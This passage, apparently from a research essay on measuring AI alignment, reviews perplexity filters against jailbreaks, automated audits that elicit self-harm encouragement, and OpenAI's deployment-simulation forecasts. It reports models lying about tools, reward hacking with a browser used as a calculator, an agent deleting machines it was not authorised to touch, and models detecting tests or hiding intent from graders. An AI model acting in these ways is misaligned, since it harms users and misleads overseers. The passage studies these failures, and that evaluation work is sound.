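| Ordinary message | 200 | 600 | 3 | 3 |
| Gibberish | 20 | 220 | 11 | 11 |
| Document with hidden gibberish | 2,000 | 6,160 | 3.08 | 11 |
| One word repeated | 200 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The length of the window matters too. With a 200-token window, the hidden stretch raises the worst average to only 3.8 nats. With a very short window, even a few unusual tokens can raise the average too much. A foreign surname of three tokens at 10 nats each raises the average to 5.6 nats in an 8-token window, but only to about 4 in a 20-token window.

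Checking windows also makes longer texts more likely to be excluded, because they contain more windows that could exceed the threshold. Suppose one in 10,000 separate 8-token windows of ordinary text exceeds it, and that the windows are independent. A 2,000-token text contains 250 windows and has a 2.5% chance of exclusion. A 100,000-token record of an agent's work contains 12,500 and has a 71% chance. A threshold tuned on short prompts could therefore unintentionally exclude most long agent tasks.

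The last row of the table shows why a plausibility test may need a minimum loss as well as a maximum. Base models predict repetition very easily, so a word repeated 200 times scores as more plausible than any real message. Graham and colleagues therefore report only contexts with an average loss between 3 and 9 nats, a range they matched to human-written text. People's fluency ratings for a sample had a correlation of 0.94 with the scores. Those contexts were between 10 and 100 tokens long, so the range may not suit long documents, where a model has more earlier text to predict from.

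A context can score in the right range and still not make sense. In one task from Graham and colleagues, a story about a politician's healthcare plan ends with economists judging the plan, and the method has to make "rash" a more likely last word than "sound". The method replaced a sentence of the story with a garbled string about shingles and fever, which worked because "rash" also has a medical meaning. The researchers inspect outputs by hand to tell such artefacts from informative results, and anyone who reports a failure in a "plausible" context should do the same.

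### The scoring model and the threshold

If the model under test scores its own contexts, each model faces a different set of them, which makes models hard to compare. A model could even pass because it assigns low probability to its worst contexts, which excludes them from the test. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) raises the comparison problem and adds that a large neural network is hard to interpret, takes a lot of compute to run and is vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

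They use a much simpler model, a bigram model, which predicts each token only from the one before it. It is built from a table of how often each token follows each other token in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and scientific papers. Their test computes perplexity over a rolling 8-token window and rejects a text if any window reaches 38,276. They chose this threshold to pass 99.9% of ordinary text, and it also passed 99.9% of a separate collection of instructions to chatbots. The threshold is equivalent to about 10.6 nats per token. This is higher than the ceiling of 9 in *ContextBench*, but the two numbers are not comparable, because a bigram model uses so little context that it gives all text a high perplexity. A claim that gives a perplexity threshold therefore has no definite meaning unless it names the model that computes the perplexity.

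Boreiko and colleagues then tested five attack methods on ten open models, using 300 harmful requests. The two methods that produce the least natural text almost always failed when they didn't account for the filter, because it blocked most of the gibberish they relied on. When the search considered only inputs that pass the filter, the stronger of the two succeeded on 82% of requests on average, compared with 89% without a filter.

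A stricter threshold lowers the attack success rate more. On Llama 2 7B, the strongest attack succeeded 63% of the time when the threshold passed 99.9% of ordinary text. In a smaller test of 50 requests on the same model, it rarely succeeded more than 25% of the time when the threshold passed only 95%. A developer who reports a low failure rate over plausible contexts may therefore have improved the model, or may have excluded 5% of ordinary text instead of 0.1%.

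The choice of scoring model made less difference, at least in this case. Boreiko and colleagues replaced the bigram table with Llama 2's own probabilities and adapted the attack. It succeeded on 62% of the 50 requests under either filter, but the search needed about four and a half times as much computing with the Llama 2 filter. They argue that a search that needs more computing can create a false impression of safety, because an evaluator with a fixed computing budget finds fewer of the existing failures.

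### Why fluent prompts can still misalign a model

The mixture argument of Wolf and colleagues uses text that an ill-behaved author would write. Such an author can be fluent, so the argument doesn't depend on gibberish. The prompts need not be unusual for such an author either, because the stronger result they prove in their appendix, Theorem 5, covers most sufficiently long prompts drawn from the ill-behaved component $\mathbb{P}_-$.

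Sentences vary in how much evidence they give that $\mathbb{P}_-$ is the author, and the theorem also assumes that the variance of the total evidence in a text stays below $\sigma^2$ per sentence. Then, for any $\epsilon, \delta > 0$, a prompt sampled from $\mathbb{P}_-$ pushes the model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the prompt is more than twice as long as Theorem 1 requires and longer than $4\sigma^2/(\beta^2\delta)$ sentences.

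A prompt of $n$ sentences carries at least $\beta n$ nats of evidence on average, but a particular prompt may carry less, and both conditions allow for this. A one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality shows that once $n$ exceeds $4\sigma^2/(\beta^2\delta)$, at most a share $\delta$ of prompts carry less than $\beta n/2$ nats. Doubling the length from Theorem 1 compensates for using $\beta n/2$ instead of $\beta n$.

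If $\alpha = 10^{-6}$, $\beta = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$ as before, and $\delta = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 1$, then twice the length from Theorem 1 is 35 sentences and the other minimum is 40. So at least 90% of prompts longer than 40 sentences (about 800 tokens, at 20 tokens per sentence) will work. Wolf and colleagues estimate that $\sigma/\beta$ is between 0.35 and 1 for the Llama models.

What would a plausibility test make of these prompts? The answer follows from the paper's assumptions in one line. Since $\mathbb{P}_-$ has weight $\alpha$ in the model, $\mathbb{P}(s) \ge \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_-(s)$ for every prompt $s$, and therefore

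$$-\log \mathbb{P}(s) \;\le\; -\log \mathbb{P}_-(s) + \log\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

However long the prompt, its total surprisal under the whole model is at most $\log(1/\alpha)$ nats higher than under the ill-behaved component. For $\alpha = 10^{-6}$ this is 13.8 nats, or 0.017 per token over 800 tokens. If the prompt averages 3 nats per token under the component, like ordinary text, it averages at most 3.02 under the whole model. Wolf and colleagues estimate that $\log(1/\alpha)$ is at most 30 nats in Llama, and even at 30 the difference is less than 0.04 per token over 800 tokens. Averaging over short windows doesn't help much either. If all 13.8 nats fell within one 8-token window, that window's average would rise from 3 to 4.7, still far below 11.

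This result is derived from assumptions rather than experiments, and it concerns the model's own distribution $\mathbb{P}$, whereas the proposal uses a separate base model. For the result to carry over, the base model must satisfy $p_{\text{base}}(s) \ge c\,\mathbb{P}_-(s)$ for text $s$ from the ill-behaved component, with some $c$ that doesn't shrink quickly as the prompt gets longer. There is some reason to expect this, because in Wolf and colleagues' account the components reflect different sources of training text, which the base model also learned from. If post-training only reduced the bad component's weight, then $c$ is the larger weight it had before post-training, and the penalty is even smaller than 13.8 nats.

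Post-training may also change what the ill-behaved component writes. Wolf and colleagues found $\beta$ to be about five times smaller for a pretrained Llama than for the chat version, which suggests that at least one component had changed. Suppose the change adds an average of $d$ nats per token to the text's surprisal under the base model. The total increase grows with length, and the average per token doesn't shrink. But for a threshold with room for ordinary variety to exclude fluent text, $d$ would probably have to be a few nats, and a base model that gave readable English such low probability wouldn't be very good.

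So a plausibility threshold only partly answers the triviality objection. It excludes strings that nobody would type, but if one bad plausible context is enough to fail a model, any model that fits the mixture assumptions still fails. The models with $\alpha = 10^{-6}$ and $\alpha = 10^{-12}$ would again get the same verdict, because $\alpha$ has almost no effect after dividing by the number of tokens.

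A limit on context length can distinguish the two models again. Suppose the scope includes only plausible contexts of up to 20 sentences, and each sentence carries exactly one nat of evidence. After 20 sentences, the weight of the ill-behaved component is 99.8% in the first model and 0.05% in the second. Wolf and colleagues mention that limiting prompts might serve as a guardrail in theory. However, a claim with such a limit leaves out long conversations and most agent work.

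### Searches that favour realistic prompts

Whether real models fit the mixture assumptions is still uncertain, so it helps to look at what happens when researchers search for bad behaviour and favour readable prompts. Besides the tests on harmful requests described earlier, Li and colleagues used their investigator agents to look for more everyday failures. An investigator receives a target response $y$ and writes a prompt $x$ that might produce it. Its training rewards a high $p_m(y \mid x)$, where $m$ is the target model, and it also rewards variety and penalises prompts that $m$ finds surprising. If all three terms have equal weight, the ideal investigator samples from

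$$p_m(x \mid y) \propto p_m(x)\,p_m(y \mid x).$$

These are the prompts most likely to have come before $y$ if $m$ had written the whole exchange. This neatly formalizes the search for plausible bad contexts. But in an experiment on recovering web text, the weight on fluency was only 0.1, which let the investigator trade plausibility for success more readily than the formula suggests.

Li and colleagues tested an investigator model on 3,600 false claims based on common misconceptions and 3,804 descriptions of aberrant behaviour from a diagnostic manual of mental disorders. The investigator wrote 25 prompts for each item, and they kept the one that worked best. With these prompts, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct supported the false claim in 85% of cases and showed the aberrant behaviour in 81%. An investigator trained only to guess which prompt preceded a response, and not yet to make its prompts more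 effective, reached 82% and 76%. Most of the success therefore came without much optimisation, which makes it harder to dismiss the prompts as products of an extreme search.

The percentages still count behaviours for which the best of 25 prompts worked, so they are not failure rates in use. A user who types one question faces much lower odds. The same small model also served as both target and judge, and some of its verdicts look doubtful. In one case the prompt was a first-person account of turning into a vampire, and the judge counted the model's continuation of the story as support for the claim that vampire bites turn people into vampires. In other cases the prompt was an ordinary question, such as one about how matadors provoke bulls.

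Transluce, a non-profit research lab where several of Li's co-authors work, has since searched for rarer and more serious behaviour. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a page that introduces research groups to job seekers, outlines the method. Transluce trains agents by reinforcement learning to write realistic prompts in ordinary language, and has tested them on open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The agents found models that encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts.

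The difficulty with rare behaviour is that a search gets no feedback. If a response shows the behaviour once in 10,000 samples, an agent that samples 25 responses to its prompt will see it about 0.25% of the time, and can't tell a slightly better prompt from a slightly worse one. Transluce guides the search with what it calls the propensity bound, or PRBO, a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's responses meet a stated criterion. A general inequality shows how a lower bound can avoid waiting for the rare event. Let $r$ be any distribution over responses that all count as misbehaviour in context $x$. Then

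$$\log q_M(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim r}\left[\log M(y \mid x) - \log r(y)\right].$$

An evaluator can sample bad responses from $r$, which might be a model instructed to misbehave, and compute the probability that $M$ would have given each one. This gives a lower bound on the probability that $M$ responds badly. A high bound on a plausible context disproves any alignment claim that covers that context, but a low bound does not confirm the claim, because $r$ may have missed the bad responses that $M$ is most likely to give.

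Some automated audits have a language model invent contexts instead of scoring them. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool that takes a description of a behaviour, generates scenarios for it, and reports how often and how severely the behaviour appears. Its judgements agree well with human labels, and it reliably distinguishes ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Such results cover whatever scenarios the generating model tends to produce. This can be a sensible scope, but the frequencies within it depend on the generator and may have little to do with how people use the model being tested.

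*BLOOM-WILT*, an extension of the tool, shows how much an audit's result depends on the search. In a test of whether Qwen3.5-4B would encourage self-harm, the average score was 51% when the audit kept the best of several ordinary attempts at each scenario. It rose to 66% when the auditing model revised its messages in light of earlier scores, and to 100% when the method also steered the sampling of responses towards the behaviour. Across four small models and eight behaviours, the stronger search changed which models looked safest.

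The project checks plausibility on the output side, using the average probability that the unmodified model gives each token of the response. Under steering, this average rose from 51% to 56%. But averages hide improbable tokens in responses just as they do in contexts. In a 200-token response where every token has a probability of 42%, lowering five of them to 2% reduces the geometric mean only to 39%, but the chance of the unmodified model producing all five is about three in a billion. The model may reach equally bad responses in other ways, so this isn't the elicitation probability, but it shows that a response can have a natural-looking average and still be very unlikely.

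None of this measures how realistic the auditor's own messages are. The judge marks a transcript down if the auditor directly tells the model to misbehave, which removes one kind of contrived success. *BLOOM-WILT* notes that its scenarios are still sometimes contrived and suggests seeding the auditor with real users' messages. A windowed perplexity score on the inputs would be easy to add, but it would catch only odd wording and miss contrived scenarios written in fluent prose. An audit therefore also needs a judge that compares its scenarios with real conversations.

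### Ordinary contexts that a threshold leaves out

Perplexity measures how predictable a text's wording is, not how likely the situation it describes is. A fluent sentence about Carlsmith's bridge in Indiana being hit by a bomb, an asteroid and lightning at the same time would pass most perplexity thresholds, while a server log that an agent reads every day might fail.

Logs and code are full of strings that no model can predict because a computer generated them at random. A 64-character hexadecimal hash carries 177 nats. If each token covers two characters, the hash is 32 tokens at 5.5 nats each, so a ceiling of 5 nats per token would exclude every context that contains one. On the same assumption, random data in the common base64 format averages about 8.3 nats per token, not far below gibberish. Both kinds of string may appear in an everyday request to fix a broken program.

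Agents also misbehave in these contexts. An agent that can't find a file or is denied permission may try an unsafe workaround. An evaluator who screens out contexts with messy error messages could remove the ones where this happens, and so report a better result.

The filter can also reject most requests in a particular language. When Boreiko and colleagues translated their 300 requests and ran the same filter on them, it rejected 0.3% in English, 29% in German, 38% in French and 69% in Finnish. It rejected none in Chinese or Korean, even though the text used to build the table was officially English only. The requests were the same in every language, so their content doesn't explain the gap. They find that languages with complex word forms tend to do worse, and they attribute part of the problem to tokenisers designed around English. A claim limited to requests that pass this filter would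 cover almost all of these requests in English but fewer than a third in Finnish.

A base model's training data ends at some date, so the model assigns low probability to names and products that appear later. In a headline of twelve tokens, one new name at 12 nats raises the average from 3 nats per token to 3.75, which would pass a generous threshold but might fail a strict one. *ContextBench* includes a model that researchers had trained to produce hostile output when its prompt contains news headlines from 2023, as a stand-in for a model that changes its behaviour after release. For a base model whose training stopped earlier, those headlines are among the least predictable text in ordinary use, so a strict threshold would tend to exclude the contexts that trigger the hostile output.

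The best way to check a plausibility test is to run it on contexts known to be real and count how many it rejects for each language, document type and length. If the test rejected ordinary German prompts at the same rate as the translated requests, a developer with many German users would have to admit that the alignment claim leaves out more than a quarter of the prompts those users send.

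## Measuring misbehaviour on real user traffic

Records of real use contain the contexts that users actually sent, so a developer who has them doesn't need a base model to judge which contexts are plausible. In November 2021, an alignment researcher proposed measuring alignment by how often a model obviously does worse on a task than it could. Human contractors with detailed instructions would judge this, possibly on prompts taken from real use.

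Under the proposal's definition, a response is misaligned only if the model could have given the response the user wanted and could tell that the user wanted it. This is close to Carlsmith's distinction between bad objectives and incompetence, but contractors can apply it using a list of what current models can do. A 2021 language model that got long multiplication wrong would not count as misaligned, because it couldn't have done better, but one that swore at a user for no reason would. The researcher hoped the method could eventually support a guarantee that fewer than 2% of a model's outputs are obviously misaligned. They also warned that the measure ignores how much harm a failure does, and that a model could probably do well on it without any progress on detecting deception.

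Developers can raise a model's score on any fixed set of test prompts by training on similar prompts, without improving the model much elsewhere. The researcher argued that this wouldn't matter if the prompts came from real use. A model that always behaves well on the inputs it receives in deployment is doing what we want, even if its developer achieved this by training to the test.

This is true of all of a model's use but not of a sample of it. A developer could train on 100,000 logged conversations until no failures remained in them, and the model might still fail in next week's conversations. Fresh conversations solve that problem, and a popular product supplies plenty. The harder problem is that the developer fits the model to the labels, so if the labellers overlook some kind of failure, training won't remove it and may even favour it over failures they notice.

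### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A developer deciding whether to release a new model needs to know how it will behave, but records of past use show only how the old model behaved. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI tries to predict the new model's behaviour using a method called deployment simulation.

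Suppose a user sent ChatGPT five messages about a tax form. The method picks one message at random, say the third, and deletes everything after it. The new model then receives the remaining conversation and writes its own reply to the third message. OpenAI repeats this for a large random sample of messages, after automatically removing information that identifies the users.

An automated audit first searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. Researchers add anything important to their list, set fixed grading instructions for each item, and have a language model grade every reply. The share of replies that show each misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release. If OpenAI releases the model, it runs the same graders on real traffic to check the forecast.

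In symbols, let $X$ be the new model, $Y$ the old one, and $D_Y$ the distribution of conversation openings from $Y$'s deployment. For a category of misbehaviour $c$, the method estimates

$$r_c(X \to Y) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim D_Y}\left[\,q_{X,c}(h)\,\right],$$

where $q_{X,c}(h)$ is the elicitation probability of $c$ when $X$ responds to the opening $h$. This is the mean rate from the restricted definition, with the old model's contexts standing in for the new model's. The method also stops after a single reply, so it can't show how a user would react or what the model would do next. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the estimates.

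The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, excluding some groups of users and products. The conversations came from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which write out private reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or harmful treatment of the user, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and nine concern misaligned conduct, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

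### Three predictions about GPT-5.4

The main test was a set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 based on conversations with GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues preregistered three hypotheses, filing them publicly before looking at the results. They predicted that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming every rate stayed the same as the previous model's. They also predicted that it would be more accurate than Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI uses this set in the safety reports it publishes with new models. Finally, they predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in 0.003% or more of responses.

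Challenging Prompts can't forecast a rate directly, because the prompts are much harder than ordinary ones. Williams and colleagues therefore converted the test scores into real-world rates with a formula they fitted separately for each category. Each fit used data from only three earlier models, so this was a fairly weak competing forecasting method.

They scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real count. For a forecast rate $p$ and a real rate $\theta$, the score is

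$$L(p) = -\left[\theta \log p + (1-\theta)\log(1-p)\right],$$

and lower is better. They then averaged the difference between the two methods' scores over the categories. The p-value is the chance of an average at least this favourable to the simulation if each category were equally likely to favour either method.

| Version of the forecasts | Against unchanged rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
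|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before anyone on the team saw the outcomes | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| Final, with corrections made after seeing the outcomes | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The second version includes improvements the team made to the simulation after the release. The third corrects a coding mistake in Challenging Prompts and a miscopied GPT-5.2 rate, both of which had made the simulation look better. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the final result against Challenging Prompts doesn't count as confirmation, even though it is below the usual cutoff of 0.05. Only the first row tests what OpenAI could have known on the day of release, and in that row the simulation didn't beat either alternative by a convincing margin.

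A few categories explain most of the failure to beat unchanged rates. The table gives cases per 100,000 responses.

| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Confirmation hacking (asking needless questions instead of doing the task) | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
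| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which the old rate gave no reason to expect. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose by a fifth. The scoring rule weights common categories much more heavily, so it penalises an error of the same factor about 70 times as much for fabricated facts as for extremism, which had 4.6 cases per 100,000. If fabricated facts alone were left out, the simulation would score better overall than the simplest possible forecast. The p-value of 0.66 therefore doesn't show that the simulation is useless, but the study provides no evidence that it beats that forecast overall.

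### The more favourable figures

OpenAI emphasises how often the simulation predicted the direction of change. Among harmful-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. Three of the six Challenging Prompts failures were for extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer to the test prompts, so the test predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. Across all 27 comparisons, including those where little changed, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

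A developer also can't know before release which rates will change a lot, so it can't tell where the 92% applies. It can only see where the simulation predicts a large change. In eight of the 20 categories, the GPT-5.4 forecast differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The real rate moved in the predicted direction in five of those eight, and in the opposite direction for harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking.

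Part of the difference arises because Williams and colleagues worked out the direction of each change by comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one. Any constant error in the simulator then cancels out, whereas comparing a simulation with real traffic leaves the error in. Someone who wants to claim that a new model is better than its predecessor should therefore simulate both.

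Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale, over 60 combinations of category and release. A high correlation is unsurprising because some categories are a hundred times more common than others and usually stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, their published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast.

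The typical size of the error is more informative. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which introduced the method, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with this error would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. Underestimates are the dangerous errors when claiming that a model's rate of misbehaviour is below some threshold, and the GPT-5.4 forecast was too low in eight of the eleven harmful-content categories. With errors of this size, a forecast just under the threshold gives little assurance that the real rate will also be under it.

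### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for a behaviour that first appeared with GPT-5.1. Models sometimes used a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if they had run a search. Williams and colleagues call this calculator hacking and treat it as a form of reward hacking, in which a model does something that training rewarded but its developers didn't want.

Calculator hacking is also the best example of the method finding something new. When Williams and colleagues later simulated GPT-5.1's release, the automated audit found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have caught it in advance. The replayed conversations came from the previous model, but the new model could start calculator hacking even if none of them contained it.

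It is less clear what we can infer from this about other new behaviours. An audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, as predicted. The 0.003% threshold assumes that the audit catches any behaviour that occurs at least ten times. A behaviour exactly at the threshold would occur about 20 times on average in 700,000 responses, and fewer than ten times only 0.5% of the time. The arithmetic is correct, but the evidence for the assumption is one success, with a behaviour that in GPT-5.1 was the most frequent misalignment in the whole study.

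For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. A forecast of no change would have been 11 per 100,000, which is also too low but much closer.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This separates the total error into two ratios:

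$$\frac{r_{\text{real}}}{r(5.4 \to 5.2)} = \frac{r_{\text{real}}}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}.$$

The first ratio on the right compares the same model on conversations from the same source, so any difference comes from the artificial environment. In the second, only the source of the conversations changes. The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that the simulation ran the model through different software from the real product. They have since fixed this problem.

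The first published use after the paper supports this. In OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 reproduced the real rates with a median error of 1.2. This figure reflects only error from the environment, because neither the model nor the source of the conversations changed. For the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast about the same amount of disallowed content overall, but 40% more disallowed sexual content (0.07% of responses, up from 0.05%) and about 40% fewer harmful responses on mental health. OpenAI used a lenient statistical test and didn't correct for testing many categories. In ten categories with no real change, about one would pass such a test by chance.

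OpenAI had not yet compared its forecasts for the previous model, GPT-5.5, with what happened after release, which is the last step of the method. It had changed the simulation too much since the GPT-5.5 safety report for the comparison to be fair, but it says it will prioritise making such comparisons in future. The main evidence on whether forecasts made before a release come true is still the mixed result for GPT-5.4.

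### Why tools are hard to simulate

An ordinary chat reply depends only on the text before it, so replaying that text is enough to test a model. An agent's work also depends on things outside the conversation, such as files, websites and the results of programs, which may have changed since the original user asked for help. A single task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and rebuilding the original state of every system is often impractical. But letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

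Williams and colleagues instead use another language model to simulate the tools. When the agent issues a command, the simulator writes a result that the real tool might have returned. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, using GPT-5.5 as the new agent and GPT-5.4 as the simulator.

On its own, the simulator wasn't convincing. A discriminator, also based on GPT-5.4, was given a real and a simulated continuation of the same task in random order and had to identify the real one. It chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. After these additions, the discriminator chose the simulated continuation 49.5% of the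 time, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing.

The record of the original task lets the simulator reproduce tool failures. If the old agent's command failed because a service was briefly down, the simulator can make the same command fail for the new agent. This matters for alignment because unexpected tool failures often lead agents to misbehave, so a simulator in which everything worked would probably make them look better behaved than they are. The record is less useful when the new agent approaches the task very differently, because the simulator then has to invent more of the results.

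A win rate near 50% shows that this discriminator couldn't tell real from simulated. The researchers had repeatedly revised the instructions for both the simulator and the discriminator, so a different discriminator might find signs that this one missed. A simulated result can also be plausible but wrong, for example if the simulator reports that a test passed when it would really have failed. Comparing rates of misbehaviour is a more relevant check. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 and simulated tools, the rates matched the real ones to roughly within the margin of error. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

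Such simulations can reveal serious failures that a test for harmful text alone would miss. In one from the GPT-5.6 Sol tests, a user authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. When it couldn't find them, it picked three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that someone's unsaved work might be lost.

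### Whether the model can tell it is a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) say in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this has already affected the results of alignment tests. Replayed conversations should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested than invented ones do, and Williams and colleagues measured the difference.

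GPT-5.2 produced the responses, and a separate run of GPT-5.2 read each finished conversation and classified it as real use or a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with between 98.9% and 100% for six groups of traditional evaluations, which included coding tasks, mathematics problems and scenarios designed to tempt a model into scheming. It mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. In most of the real conversations it mistook for tests, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

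Williams and colleagues also measured how often GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen. It did so in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones, compared with 62% of the scheming scenarios and 76% of the tests for reward hacking.

The detector results in OpenAI's post don't quite support its conclusion that models don't seem able to distinguish simulated conversations from real ones. The same kinds of user message appear in both, so a detector that reacts to homework questions will flag both about equally often, whether or not it could tell them apart side by side. A better argument for chat is that when the new model starts to write, almost everything in its context is a real conversation, which leaves few clues beyond an old date or earlier replies in another model's style. Tool results give agents additional clues, so the direct comparison with a discriminator matters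 more for them.

Averages can also hide important cases. One alignment researcher asked whether the few simulated conversations in which the model mentions being tested are concentrated in situations important for safety. If so, a low overall rate would not be very reassuring, because the model would be most likely to suspect a test in those situations.

The same benefit may be possible without user data. Ivanov says he made LURE, a set of scheming tests, indistinguishable from real use. Such tests could cover situations that ordinary users rarely create, but they wouldn't show how often those situations occur.

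### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. Its creators gathered them in 2023 and 2024 by giving people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to have their chats published. Williams's team regenerated the last response in 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

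Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a category 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An outsider could therefore use WildChat to notice that a category of misbehaviour is far more common than a company claims, but usually not to determine which of two similar models is better.

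*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) looks more closely at where public chat data fails as a substitute for real traffic. With two more models included, 95% of the predictions fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. WildChat conversations reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, even though they were years older than the behaviour. But for the six categories most closely connected with agents' work, including calculator hacking, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Most WildChat conversations are short exchanges without tools, and about two thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages.

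They also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, which no company could do with private data. They sent 10,000 prompts to each model and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each response was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long scenarios to look for serious misbehaviour such as deception or evading oversight. For those eleven, the two rankings agreed almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97.

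Sheahan and Carroll's more cautious explanation is that Petri's overall scores largely reflect everyday failures, such as making things up or complying too readily. This seems more likely than ordinary chats revealing which models are prone to serious deception, given that 3% of the WildChat sample consisted only of a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll also worry that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Using another judge hardly changed the ranking, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

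### What the graders can miss

Every rate in these studies is a rate of grader verdicts. If the true rate of some misbehaviour is $q$, the grader catches a share $s$ of the real cases, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the good responses, then the reported rate is

$$r = s\,q + f\,(1-q).$$

Suppose that 20 in 100,000 responses are bad, and that the grader catches 80% of them and wrongly flags one good response in 10,000. Per 100,000 responses, it will flag 16 bad ones and about 10 good ones, or 26 in total. If a new model misbehaves just as often but its failures are harder to detect, so that the grader catches only 40% of them, the total drops to 18 and misbehaviour appears to have fallen by almost a third.

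OpenAI uses the same grader on simulated and real traffic, so checking the forecast after release won't reveal the grader's errors. If the grader misses 60% of failures in the simulation, it will miss about 60% in real traffic too, and the forecast will still match the measured rate. An accurate forecast therefore shows that the simulation predicts the grader's verdicts, but someone has to check separately that those verdicts are right.

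False alarms are easier to find than missed failures because a person can read the flagged responses. In its safety report for GPT-5.5, OpenAI traced one bad score to users who had asked for translations of text with disallowed content. OpenAI's rules allow such translations. Missed failures are in responses that weren't flagged, which nobody has a reason to read.

Some failures only become visible once the user replies. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had language models read real conversations in which the user's mood got worse and judge whether the assistant had caused it. In one case, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, but it was unclear whether they meant cells or whole rows. The assistant wrote code that deleted whole rows without asking or making a backup, and the user ran it and complained that all the data was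 gone. In another case, the assistant ended eight messages in a row with the same unnecessary question. Deployment simulation stops before the user's reply and grades only the last response, so it could easily miss both.

Deception is a more serious gap. The grader for fabricated facts looks for cases where the model presents something as true although its chain of thought indicates that it isn't. A model that invents the same fact without writing down any doubts doesn't meet this description. Williams and colleagues accept that detecting deceptive or strategic behaviour often requires the model to reveal its intent in its reasoning. They think this generally works today, but warn that future models may skip important steps, reason in ways that are harder to read, or learn to hide their intent.

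When the grader in the WildChat tests couldn't see the reasoning, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is mildly encouraging for outside researchers, who usually can't see the reasoning either. However, the comparison doesn't measure deception that leaves no trace, because the real rates came from graders that relied on the reasoning.

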